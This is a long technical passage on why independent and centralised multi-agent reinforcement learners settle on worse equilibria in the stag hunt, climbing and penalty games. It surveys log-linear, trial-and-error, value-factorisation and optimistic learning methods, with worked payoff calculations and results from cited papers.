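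At T = 0.1, agents at (A, A) take about 44,000 revisions on average to reach (B, B), and about 970 million to get back. A run of 10,000 revisions that starts at (A, A) therefore has roughly an 80% chance of never reaching (B, B), which would make the stag equilibrium look stable to someone who watched only that run.

In the stag hunt, independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium that best withstands their partners' mistakes, and more samples or a larger network will not change that. Garrido-Merchán draws this as a general lesson from the example, but it does not apply to all cooperative learning, because log-linear learning favours the best outcome in a common-reward game.

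### The same rule with a common reward

When all agents receive the same reward, that reward is a potential function for the game, so agents using log-linear learning at a low temperature play a joint action with the highest reward most of the time. This is (A, A) in the climbing game, with a reward of 11, and either of the two equilibria with a reward of 10 in the penalty game.

Reaching that equilibrium can take a very long time. The probability that an agent picks an action that earns less than its best reply falls exponentially with the forgone payoff divided by T. The barrier to leaving an equilibrium is the smallest total payoff that agents must forgo along any path out.

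In the climbing game, the path out of (B, B) that loses the least payoff starts when the row agent moves to C, which lowers the payoff from 7 to 6. The column agent then moves from B to A, which lowers it from 6 to 0. The row agent's best reply is A, which takes the agents to (A, A). The total loss is 1 + 6 = 7. A second path, through (C, B), (C, C) and (A, C), has the same total loss.

| Game | Cost of leaving the worse equilibrium | Cost of leaving the better one |
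|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 | 1 |
| Climbing game | 7 | 11 |
| Penalty game | 2 | 10 |

The average wait grows like e^(cost/T). For the climbing game this gives:

| Temperature | Long-run share of time at (A, A) | Average revisions from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150 |
| 1 | 97% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 2.8 million |
| 0.25 | over 99.9999% | 2.9 trillion |

The long-run prediction is most precise at low temperatures, but at those temperatures it takes too long to emerge for anyone to observe it. If the agents start from a random joint action at T = 0.25, they first settle at (B, B) about two times in three. A training run of any practical length will then end there, even though (A, A) accounts for nearly all of the long-run time. In the penalty game at the same temperature, leaving (B, B) takes only about 3,000 revisions, because one agent can accept a loss of 2 points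 and its partner's best reply then completes the move to a good equilibrium.

Lowering the temperature during training helps only if it is done very slowly. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving (B, B) in a given revision is about ½e^(−7/T). If T is 7/ln t after t revisions, this chance is 1/(2t). These chances sum to infinity over all future revisions, so the agents eventually escape. If T is half this value at each revision, the sum is finite and the agents may stay at (B, B) forever. On the slower schedule, T is still about 0.5 after a million revisions and 0.34 after a billion.

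*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), in its review of earlier work, credits Glenn Ellison with the observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population between stable states. The wait can be much shorter when the population can move through a series of nearby states.

### Selection depends on how deviations arise

Mailath and colleagues' result assumes that agents deviate equally often in every state. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) objected that this is hard to defend if deviations represent experiments. Agents that already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while agents at a poor equilibrium have more.

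The example is a coordination game that pays each agent 8 if both play the first action and 6 if both play the second. If their actions differ, the agent who played the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. With equal deviation rates, a large population ends up at the equilibrium worth 6. If agents instead deviate with probability ε near that equilibrium but only ε^a near the better one, the prediction for a large population reverses once a exceeds about 3/2. In the eleven-agent stag hunt, leaving the better equilibrium takes four deviations at rate ε^a, and leaving the worse one takes eight at rate ε. The threshold there is 2, because the four deviations become rarer than the eight when 4a > 8.

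Bergin and Lipman then proved that if deviation rates may vary freely from state to state, suitable small rates can produce any long-run pattern that is possible without deviations, including permanent play of any strict equilibrium. The precise predictions of the 1993 models therefore come from their restrictions on the rates.

This works only if the rates shrink at different speeds. If agents at the better equilibrium always deviate a tenth as often as agents elsewhere, the selected equilibrium stays the same as ε approaches zero. In an actual training run, however, ε is fixed, so a large constant factor can matter a great deal.

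The climbing game shows how much the kind of deviation matters. Suppose agents still revise one at a time, but the revising agent plays its best reply with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses among all three actions at random. The size of a loss no longer affects how often an agent makes the mistake. From (B, B), a single random switch to A can lead both agents to (A, A), because the partner's best reply is also A. From (A, A), a random switch to either B or C can start a move to (B, B). The agents therefore leave (A, A) twice as often as they leave (B, B), and as ε shrinks, their share of time at the best equilibrium approaches one third, with two thirds at the worse one. They also move between equilibria much faster, taking about 600 revisions on average to leave (B, B) when ε = 0.01.

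### Rules that aim for the better equilibrium

If the pattern of deviations decides the outcome, a designer can choose the pattern. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) restates a well-known learning rule designed this way, in which each agent observes only its own actions and payoffs. An agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its usual action, except that it experiments with a small probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. If its action or payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent. A discontent agent chooses an action at random. It then becomes content with that action with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it received, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

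Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 5 gives each agent 0.8 when both hunt the stag and 0.4 when both hunt hares. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, content agents experiment with probability 0.0001 at either equilibrium, so neither is easier to leave. But when both agents are discontent, they are about 40 times as likely to settle on the stag as on hares. If they happen to hunt the stag together, both become content with probability ε^0.4, or about 0.16. If they both hunt hares, the probability is ε^1.2, or about 0.004.

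As ε approaches zero, this rule selects the joint actions with the highest total payoff, whether or not they are equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leads to mutual cooperation. The guarantee requires every agent to follow the rule and the game to be interdependent. In an interdependent game, any group of agents can always change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. The stag hunt, the climbing game and the penalty game are all interdependent.

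Trial-and-error learning is a related rule that favours equilibria. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) describes how it adds two intermediate moods, hopeful and watchful. If a content agent's payoff changes while it repeats its usual action, it waits another round before reacting, so a partner's brief experiment does not make it discontent. When a content agent experiments, it keeps the new action only if its payoff improved. No agent can improve its payoff alone at a Nash equilibrium, so agents leave one only when at least two of them experiment. In interdependent games, the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If the game has no pure equilibrium, it selects a compromise between total payoff and stability.

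Taupin and colleagues improve the rule by having an agent stop experimenting once it earns the highest possible payoff of 1. If some joint action gives every agent 1, the agents reach such an outcome with probability 1 and stay there, even with ε fixed. Every single-step no-conflict game has such an outcome once each agent's payoffs are scaled so that its own maximum is 1. The improved rule therefore solves all three example games, provided the designer knows each agent's maximum payoff in advance. The theorem gives no bound on how long the agents take to reach the outcome. When payoffs are random, an agent could mistake noise for a change in its partners' behaviour, so a further change to the rule has agents hold their actions fixed for a period, average their payoffs and ignore small differences.

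#### Exploring less when the payoff is high

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, use a learning rule in which agents experiment less when they expect higher returns. Each agent holds a belief about its partners' policies and plays a slightly randomised best reply to it. After a long block of play, the agent may test this belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the return the agent expects and f is an increasing function.

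Suppose f(V) = V, ξ = 0.1, and the returns are the stag hunt's payoffs for one round. An agent whose belief has passed its test then explores with probability 0.0001 at the stag equilibrium and 0.01 at the hare equilibrium. One agent's exploration can be enough to break up either equilibrium, because its new behaviour can make its partner's belief fail the next test. The hare equilibrium therefore breaks up about 100 times as often as the stag equilibrium.

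With many agents, the one with the lowest return is the most likely to explore. If all agents use the same f, the rule selects approximate equilibria that make the lowest return as high as possible. These may not have the highest total return. If one equilibrium gives two agents 9 and 1 and another gives each of them 3.5, trial-and-error learning selects the first and Wang and Wu's rule selects the second. A designer can also favour one agent by giving it a different f, so that it explores more at the same return.

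The result covers games with many states and does not need a potential function, but it assumes that agents can compute best replies and that their observations are informative enough to distinguish one partner policy from another. The tests' error rate must also be much lower than the agents' exploration rate, which requires long blocks of play.

Outcomes that are better for the agents can be worse for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough of the past and observe one another accurately enough, each firm earns more than the competitive benchmark in every selected outcome. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly.

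#### From single-step games to many states

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to use these rules in games with several steps. A critic estimates the value of every combination of the agents' actions in every state. In each state, an actor then applies a rule designed for single-step games, using the critic's estimates as the payoffs. The choice of rule determines which policy is selected in the long run. Log-linear learning selects the policy that maximises the potential, if the game has one, and the content-or-discontent rule selects the policy with the highest total return, if the game in every state is interdependent.

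The test game was a two-stage stag hunt, in which two agents that hunt the stag in both stages earn 3.75 each, while two hare hunters earn 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on the hare, while the content-or-discontent rule concentrated on the stag. Both used the same game and critic, so the difference comes from the actor's rule.

Agents using this method must observe one another's actions and store the full joint table, so they lose much of what independent learning saves in information and memory. Zhang and colleagues prove only what happens in the limit and give no rate of convergence, so the waiting-time problem remains.

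### One agent that does not follow the rule

Guarantees for the content-or-discontent rule assume that every agent uses it. Shah and Marden examined what happens when one does not. If one agent acts at random forever, its partners' payoffs keep changing, so as ε approaches zero they spend almost all their time discontent and end up acting at random too. In the stag hunt, an agent in this position earns 2.25 on average, less than the 2.5 it would get by always hunting hares. An ordinary independent learner would do better against such a partner.

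An agent that never changes its action can also do damage, because it may remove the interdependence the rule relies on. In one of Shah and Marden's three-player games, once player 3 always plays the same action, player 1's payoff no longer depends on player 2, so player 1 cannot detect that its choice takes away most of player 2's payoff. Shah and Marden also construct a second game in which player 1 receives the same payoffs but should choose differently for the good of the group, so no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can be right in both games.

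A self-interested agent can also exploit the others. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.5 each for cooperation and 0.8 to a lone defector, one agent can change a parameter of its own rule so that its payoff counts twice in the total. The selected outcome is then the one where it defects and its partner cooperates. Shah and Marden prove that for every rule of this kind that maximises total payoff, there is a game in which some agent has a reason to switch to another rule.

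In a no-conflict game, all agents prefer the same outcome, so an agent that steers the group toward its own favourite also serves the others. A faulty agent is a more serious threat in these games than a self-interested one, because a single agent that keeps acting at random is enough to stop the others from settling on the best equilibrium.

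## Why seeing the partners' actions during training is not enough

Independent learners do not observe their partners' actions. Many widely used algorithms address this by training the agents on everyone's actions and observations, while giving each agent a policy that needs only its own observations to act. Whether this helps depends on which kind of uncertainty about partners causes the agents to converge to a Pareto-dominated equilibrium.

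### Two kinds of uncertainty about a partner

An agent may not know its partner's current policy. Even if it knows the policy exactly, it may be unable to predict the partner's next action, because the policy is random and will change as the partner learns.

Suppose an agent in the stag hunt knows that its partner tosses a fair coin every round to choose between stag and hare. The agent has nothing left to learn about its partner. Hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting the hare earns 2.5, so the agent correctly hunts the hare.

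Now suppose the partner always hunts the same animal, but the agent does not know which and considers both equally likely. Hunting the stag again averages 2 and hunting the hare 2.5, so the agent starts with the hare. If it learned its partner's policy, it would earn 4 with a stag hunter and 2 with a hare hunter, or 3 on average. Knowing the policy therefore adds 0.5 per round on average with this partner, but nothing with the coin-tosser.

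Early in training, partners choose between stag and hare much as if by coin toss, because their designers make them explore. Seeing a partner's action does not help, since the agents choose at the same moment and see each other's actions only afterwards. Even an agent that knows its partner's current policy exactly, but treats it as fixed, still shifts toward hunting hare, which gives its partner a reason to do the same. Not knowing the partner's policy therefore does not explain why the agents reach the worse equilibrium.

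Knowing all the payoffs is not enough either. Garrido-Merchán notes that if a team shares a reward and observes everything, planning for it is a single-agent problem, because one controller can pick the whole joint action. Separate agents can't do this. In the penalty game, the two good equilibria are both agents playing A and both playing C, so two agents that know the full table might each pick at random between A and C. They would match half the time and receive 10, and mismatch half the time and receive −100, for an average of −45.

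### Agents that store the value of every joint action

Claus and Boutilier tested the remedy in 1998. They compared independent learners with "joint-action learners", which observe their partners' actions and store a value Q(a, b) for each combination. A joint-action learner also counts how often its partner has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as the partner's policy. It then scores its own action a by

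EV(a) = Σ_b (believed probability of b) · Q(a, b).

This is the averaged action value again, computed from a table and a set of beliefs instead of directly from rewards.

Claus and Boutilier's first game had two actions and gave a reward of 10 if the agents matched and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials, joint-action learners coordinated slightly sooner than independent learners, but seeing their partners' actions made little difference. Claus and Boutilier explain that both kinds of learner use about the same values in their exploration rule.

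In the penalty game, they varied the penalty k from 0 to −100 and ran joint-action learners with two speeds of temperature decay. The agents reached a good equilibrium less often as the penalty grew, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. At −100, early exploration made A and C look so poor that the agents were almost certain to settle on (B, B). This is consistent with the average payoffs against a random partner, which are (10 + k)/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so A is better only when k is above −8. The Q-learners of Matignon and colleagues did far better at −100, but with a learning rate of 0.9 they hardly averaged past rewards at all.

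Beliefs can also make agents slow to adapt. In the climbing game, both kinds of learner first settle on (C, C), after which the column agent moves to B and the row agent should follow. If the column agent has played only B and C so far, the row agent prefers B only when

7b > 6b + 5c,

where b and c are the believed probabilities of B and C. So B must make up more than five-sixths of the history. If the column agent played C for 500 rounds before switching, the row agent needs to see 2,500 rounds of B before it follows. Claus and Boutilier report that basing beliefs on a limited window of recent play helped considerably in early experiments.

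They also argue that both kinds of learner almost surely converge to an equilibrium if they keep sampling every action while their exploration fades, but the result gives no reason to expect the best equilibrium. In the penalty game, joint-action learners at (B, B) stay there even though their tables list 10 for each of the two good equilibria.

The table becomes useful if the agents use it differently. In a version of the game with a penalty of −10, Claus and Boutilier had agents explore according to each action's best possible value. The agents did poorly because A and C both had a best value of 10, which left them no basis for choosing between the two good equilibria. Another exploration method multiplied each action's best value by the probability the agent assigned to its partner choosing the matching action. Against a random partner, this gives 3.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Agents using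 this method reached a good equilibrium every time, while ordinary joint-action learners with the same information sometimes ended at (B, B).

### What a centralised critic changes

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, using a value estimate, the critic. A centralised critic uses information from all the agents and is discarded after training. In MAA2C and MAPPO, two common methods of this kind, the critic estimates the value of the state, which is the return the agents can expect from that state under their current policies. The actor's update uses the return minus this value.

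Subtracting the state value reduces noise but does not change the average update. The policy gradient multiplies the return by ∇log π(a), and for any policy

Σ_a π(a) ∇log π(a) = 0.

Any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action therefore cancels out on average.

Other methods use a centralised critic, which estimates the value of the joint action. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, once the critics are accurate, a centralised critic gives each actor the same expected gradient as a decentralised critic, which takes only the agent's own action and observations. The centralised critic has a separate value for each partner action, but the partner's actions are sampled from its policy, and the actor's updates average over those samples. The gradients match because the decentralised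 critic's values are already averaged over the partner's actions.

The stag hunt shows both effects. Suppose both agents have softmax policies and hunt the stag half the time. The term ∇log π(a) is then 0.5 for the stag and −0.5 for the hare, and the state value is 2.25. One round of play gives a gradient estimate with these properties:

| What multiplies ∇log π(a) | Average gradient | Variance |
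|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.125 | 1.80 |
| Reward minus state value | −0.125 | 0.53 |
| Joint-action value | −0.125 | 1.80 |
| Averaged action value | −0.125 | 1.27 |

All four push the agent toward the hare at the same average speed. The state value cuts the variance by 70%, which makes progress toward the worse equilibrium steadier. The joint-action value is more detailed than the averaged action value but has a higher variance. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with accurate critics, the joint-action value's variance is never lower than the averaged action value's. The extra variance comes from the partner's action, which determines whether the stag is worth 4 or 0 in each round.

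They also ran the climbing game 50 times per method. With either type of critic, the agents converged to (C, C), worth 5. A single controller that chose both actions found (A, A), worth 11. The centralised critic can learn that (A, A) is worth 11, but while the column agent acts at random, the row agent's gradient gives that 11 the same weight as the −30 at (A, B). (C, C) is not an equilibrium, so the runs probably ended before the agents could move on to (B, B).

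In another of their examples, two agents each privately observe a random bit and must guess the other's. They receive 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A centralised critic that receives both bits can distinguish good guesses from bad ones, but neither agent sees the other's bit when it acts, so the critic's gradient averages to zero.

The theorems assume accurate critics, and in practice a centralised critic may be easier to train. In a game without random rewards, it can learn the reward for each joint action from a few samples, while an agent's own critic has to average over its partner's behaviour. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the critic's errors and the variance of the policy updates. They tested the types of critic on a wide range of common benchmarks and found no significant gap on most tasks.

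The choice of gradient can matter more than the critic. MADDPG reuses partners' old actions when it updates an agent's policy. *FACMAC* (2020) instead draws every agent's action from its current policy and improves all the policies together, which removes the outdated exploratory actions from the update. But if the joint value is a weighted sum of one term per agent, this gradient is the same as the agents' separate gradients.

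### Splitting a joint value into one value per agent

Value factorisation methods also train on joint actions. They learn a joint value Q_tot built from one value Qᵢ per agent, so each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest Qᵢ. VDN adds the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a monotonic neural network, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot. In both methods, the actions that the agents choose separately together maximise Q_tot.

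Monotonicity also means that an agent must rank its actions the same way whatever its partner does. In the climbing game, the row agent should prefer A to C if the column agent plays A, because the reward is 11 instead of 0, but C to A if the column agent plays B, because the reward is 6 instead of −30. No monotonic Q_tot can represent both preferences. The same is true of any common-reward game in which the agents have to match each other's choices.

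A factored network therefore has to settle for an approximation. It minimises the squared error, with each joint action counting in proportion to how often the agents sample it. If they sample all nine equally often, the best fits to the climbing game are:

| Joint action | True reward | Best additive fit (VDN) | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 11 | −9.2 | 4.25 |
| (B, B) | 7 | −9.9 | −17.7 |
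| (C, B) | 6 | 1.4 | 4.25 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 8.8 | 5 |

(C, C) has the highest value in both fits. For the additive fit, this is because the best approximation is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. Each agent therefore ranks its actions by their average reward over the partner's choices, as an independent learner does. In a single-step game, this ranking holds whenever the agents explore independently of each other, even if they do not choose uniformly.

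The fitted values depend on how the agents play. Suppose ε is 0.3, so each agent plays its top-rated action 80% of the time. If both rate A highest, the additive fit gives 9.2 for (A, A) and −0.8 for (C, C). If both rate C highest, it gives −7.1 for (A, A) and 5.3 for (C, C). In both cases, the joint action the agents already favored gets the higher fitted value.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a theory around this feedback in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents' top-rated joint action helps determine the loss, and minimising the loss determines the next top-rated joint action. A joint action is a "stable point" if this process returns the same joint action. With an additive fit, the climbing game's stable points are (A, A) and (C, C) at ε = 0.3, and (A, A) and (B, B) at ε = 0.05. With less exploration,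 the agents can still settle on a wrong joint action, but it is (B, B) instead of (C, C).

#### Weighted and unrestricted mixing

WQMIX keeps the monotonic network but changes the weights in the loss. A joint action gets full weight if it is the current top-rated one or appears to be better, and a smaller weight α otherwise. The network can then fit promising joint actions closely while fitting bad ones less accurately.

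The best joint action can still be unstable. Tao and colleagues give a payoff table in which this happens for every α, and the climbing game is another example if the agents sample all joint actions equally. Suppose both agents already rate A highest, so (A, A) has weight 1 and every other joint action has weight α. The best monotonic fit that still rates A highest for both agents has an error of about 1,460α, mostly because it cannot represent either −30 well. A fit that rates C highest can keep (A, A) at 11 and raise (A, C), (C, A) and (C, C) to 11 as well, for a total error of 1,191α. This is smaller for any positive α, so the agents abandon A. If they explore only a little around (A, A), they rarely sample the joint actions in which both deviate, and A can remain the highest-rated action.

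Other methods drop the restriction on what the network can represent. QTRAN adds a correction term that loosens the fit for joint actions the agents would not choose. QPLEX can represent any joint value for which the agents' separate best choices form a best joint action, which includes the climbing game's table. But a network that can represent the right values may still not learn them. Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX agents keep the best joint action once they have it, but can also get stuck at suboptimal stable points.

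More expressive networks also did not reliably do better in an earlier comparison. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a version of the climbing game in which the top reward requires all agents to choose the same action. A network for the full joint table had too many joint actions to learn in the time available. Only one of the factored designs, which adds up a value for every pair of agents, ranked the best joint action correctly. The version with a value for every group of three gave that joint action a large negative value, probably because low values for its components reduced the total error over the many failed attempts, even though they made the prediction for the one success badly wrong.

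Tao and colleagues' own method trains in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the payoff the agents reached from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. If the first round of the climbing game ends at (C, C), worth 5, this leaves 6 for (A, A), 2 for (B, B), 1 for (C, B) and 0 everywhere else. Against a random partner, A now averages 2 for either agent, more than B or C, so the second round leads to (A, A). The agents still average over their partners' actions, but the −30s are now zeros. Random rewards would be a problem if the method clipped individual samples, because only the lucky ones would count.

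*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) examines the same difficulty in actor-critic methods. If one agent acts badly, the joint value falls, and its partners learn to avoid actions that were right. An additive critic keeps the agents' updates separate but cannot represent much coordination. Wang and colleagues therefore sample many joint actions, score them with the critic and train the agents only on the highest-scoring ones. But their critic uses QMIX's monotonic mixing. In the climbing game with uniform sampling, the best monotonic fit gives (C, C) a higher value than (A, A), so the selection step could discard (A, A), the joint action it is meant to find.

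### Larger tasks with a penalty for failing to coordinate

Researchers often test these methods on predator-prey tasks like that of Shi and colleagues, in which a joint catch is worth 10 and a lone attempt brings a penalty. In the single-step version, if a lone attempt costs c, attempting a catch is better only when the partner attempts one with a probability above

c/(10 + 2c).

This threshold is zero without a penalty, 1/7 for a penalty of 2 and 1/4 for a penalty of 5. A higher penalty therefore makes the task harder for learners that average over their partners, without changing the best joint behaviour.

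Shi and colleagues found failures on such tasks in 2022, and experiments by Tao and colleagues in 2026 show that these failures persist in newer factorisation methods. The newer methods did poorly on single-step games with strong penalties and on predator-prey. Tao and colleagues' multi-round method did better on both.

Results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark in which a team of units fights a computer-controlled enemy, are much weaker evidence about equilibrium selection. Tao and colleagues describe its payoffs as nearly monotonic, so a method can do well there without being able to represent a game like the climbing game. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on eight of the benchmark's maps, with five random seeds each, and the methods that can represent more payoff tables had no consistent advantage. With eight marines against nine, the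 simplest method, VDN, won 91.5% of battles, QPLEX 78.3% and QMIX 69.4%. On one of the hardest maps, QPLEX won 56.5% and QMIX 15.0%, but on another QMIX won 38.3% and QPLEX 4.2%.

Small games remain useful for this reason. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues included them in a benchmark of deep multi-agent algorithms, first released in 2020, and Li and colleagues still use its climbing game to test whether agents can escape a poor outcome.

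### Agents built on language models

A language model can read its partner's policy directly if the policy is a computer program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes agents that use OpenAI's o4-mini to take turns rewriting their own code after reading their partner's. In the climbing game they settled on (A, A) immediately, and in the penalty game they reached a good equilibrium within one update.

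Seeing the partner's code removes uncertainty about its policy, but probably does not explain the success. Playing B is a best reply to code that always plays B, so agents that only replied to each other's code could stay at (B, B). The language model also received a description of the game, and the procedure kept the pair of programs with the highest total reward from the whole run. Both features favour (A, A) regardless of what the partner's code contains. The experiment also does not test learning from rewards under exploration, because the model's weights did not change.

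In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the weights of two small language models with PPO on repeated games. Each model saw the previous round's actions. In the game of chicken, where each agent wants the other to give way, each of ten runs ended at one of the game's two pure equilibria. Neither equilibrium is better for both agents, so this result does not show that training selects a dominated one. In the stag hunt, which is more relevant, training one agent to influence its partner's learning raised the pair's total reward. Pairs without such an agent therefore cannot all have been hunting the stag every round.

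## Replacing the average over partners with the best case

According to the second premise, learners end up at the worse equilibrium because they score each action by its average return over whatever their partners currently do. One way to test this is to change how the agents score actions, keep the game and their exploration the same, and see whether the outcome changes. Optimistic learners make this change by scoring an action mainly by what it earns when the partners respond well, so a partner's early mistakes have little effect on the score.

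In Wei and Luke's three-action game, action a leads to the best outcome but looks worst against a random partner. If each agent instead scores an action by the best reward it can bring, a gets 10, c gets 7 and b gets 6. The agents then choose (a, a).

The test does not fully isolate the second premise, because it also removes the feedback loop in the fourth. A partner's shift toward the hare discourages a stag hunter only by lowering the average payoff of hunting stag, so the shift has no such effect on an agent that ignores its partner's current behaviour.

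### Three early rules

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an action's score can rise but never fall. In a single-step game the rule is

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

Each agent also keeps its preferred action until another action scores higher. This rule keeps the agents coordinated in the penalty game, where A and C can both bring 10. The first time the agents play (A, C), both actions' scores rise to 10 and both agents switch to those actions. If they later try (C, A), the new scores equal the old ones, so neither agent switches. When rewards and transitions are not random, the algorithm converges to the best joint policy.

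Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat softened the rule in 2007. Their hysteretic Q-learning uses a normal learning rate α when a reward is better than expected and a smaller one, hα, when it is worse:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + hα(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a).

With h = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with h = 0 scores never fall. For values in between, a score settles where its rises and falls balance. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q and α is small, the two scores in the stag hunt settle near

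stag: 4q/(q + h(1 − q))

hare: (3q + 2h(1 − q))/(q + h(1 − q)).

The stag scores higher when q exceeds 2h/(1 + 2h). This threshold is 2/3 for an ordinary learner (h = 1), 1/2 at h = 0.5 and 0.17 at h = 0.1. When h is below one half, the stag scores higher even against a partner choosing at random, and the same feedback loop leads both agents to the stag. The climbing game requires more optimism because of its −30 payoffs. Against a random partner, both agents rate A highest only if h is below 1/7.

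Lenient learning makes the agent less optimistic over time. The agent ignores a reward below its current estimate with probability ℓ, which starts near 1 and falls during learning. On average, this has the same effect as hysteretic learning with h = 1 − ℓ. In the stag hunt, the tipping point therefore starts near zero and climbs to 2/3, but by then both agents should be hunting the stag nearly every time, so averaging over the partner's actions no longer favors the hare. Wei and Luke compared their lenient algorithm with ordinary, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning and several other methods, and it was in the top group more often than any other.

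### The same algorithm with negative advantages removed

These rules come from Q-learning, and comparisons between algorithms rarely change only one thing. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to doing so. It changes how MAPPO, the version of PPO with a centralised critic, uses the advantage (the return minus the state value). MAPPO makes an action more likely after a positive advantage and less likely after a negative one. The modified version, OptiMAPPO, sets negative advantages to zero and keeps MAPPO's other settings.

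In the climbing game, MAPPO earned 7 per round and OptiMAPPO earned 11. In the penalty game with no penalty, both earned 10. With penalties of 25, 50, 75 and 100, MAPPO earned 2 and OptiMAPPO still earned 10. The second premise predicts this pattern for MAPPO, because A beats B against a random partner only if the penalty is below 8. Zhao and colleagues also tested two methods that change exploration instead of scoring. Both matched MAPPO, earning 7 in the climbing game and 2 in the penalty game whenever there was a penalty.

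If both agents in the stag hunt choose the stag half the time, the state value is 2.25. Depending on the partner's action, the advantage is 1.75 or −2.25 for the stag and 0.75 or −0.25 for the hare. Clipping the negative advantages to zero makes the average advantage 0.875 for the stag and 0.375 for the hare. This changes the average policy gradient from −0.125 to +0.125, so it points toward the stag. If the algorithm instead multiplies negative advantages by a number η, the gradient points toward the stag whenever η is below one half, the same threshold as for h.

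Clipping explains the climbing result less well. When both agents act at random, the expected reward is −3.4, so even a reward of 0 gives a positive advantage. The row agent's average clipped advantage is then 7.1 for C and 6.0 for A. An exact update would therefore still favour C at first. OptiMAPPO reached (A, A) anyway, so sampling noise, early errors in the value estimate or some other detail of training probably helped.

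Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is a fixed point of their update, but the same is true of the ordinary policy gradient, and the proof does not rule out convergence to a worse policy. OptiMAPPO outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 larger tasks and matched them on the rest. Most of these are robot-control and cooking tasks in which nobody has identified the competing equilibria, so they provide weaker evidence about equilibrium selection than a box-pushing task that penalises agents for pushing alone. In that task, MAPPO's return was 0 and OptiMAPPO's was 1.6, the highest possible.

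### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues designed Pareto Actor-Critic, or Pareto-AC, for no-conflict games, where each agent can assume that its partners will do whatever is best for it. For any policy πᵢ of agent i, let π₋ᵢ⁺ be the partner policies that give agent i the highest return:

π₋ᵢ⁺ ∈ arg max over π₋ᵢ of Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

An ordinary learner looks for the best reply to its partners' actual policies. Pareto-AC looks for

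πᵢ ∈ arg max over πᵢ of Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ⁺).

In a no-conflict game, the joint policy that solves this problem for one agent is also best for all the others.

The algorithm has a centralised critic that estimates the joint-action value Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ stands for the partners' actions. The actor's update multiplies the gradient of log πᵢ(aᵢ) by

max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − V(s).

The centralised critics described earlier use the partners' sampled actions at this point, and their gradients average over those samples. Pareto-AC puts the partners' best actions there instead. The critic's own training target also contains a maximum:

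r + γ · max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and aᵢ′ is the agent's own next action, drawn from its current policy. The critic thus assumes perfect play from the partners but not from the agent itself.

In the stag hunt, the stag now scores 4 and the hare 3, instead of 2 and 2.5. These scores don't depend on how the partner behaves, so an agent that directly adjusts its probability of hunting the stag always has a gradient of 4 − 3 = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, that probability rises from 0.5 to 1 in five updates, and there is no tipping point. In the climbing game, the row agent's scores become 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C.

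The agents still have to explore, because the critic learns from the joint actions they play. Until they play (A, A), the critic has no data showing that this joint action is worth 11.

#### The cost of the maximum

If each of N agents has m actions, an agent has to compare mᴺ⁻¹ combinations of partner actions for each of its own actions. With four actions each, two partners have 16 combinations and nine have 262,144. Christianos and colleagues keep the network small by giving the partners' actions to the critic as inputs. They evaluate all combinations in one parallel batch, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

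For larger teams they propose PACDCG, which approximates the joint value by a sum over agents and pairs of agents:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ).

This structure, called a coordination graph, has agents as nodes and pairs as edges. The agents pass messages along the edges to search for the best joint action without listing every combination. PACDCG works only with a common reward, and it cannot represent payoffs that depend on three agents at once.

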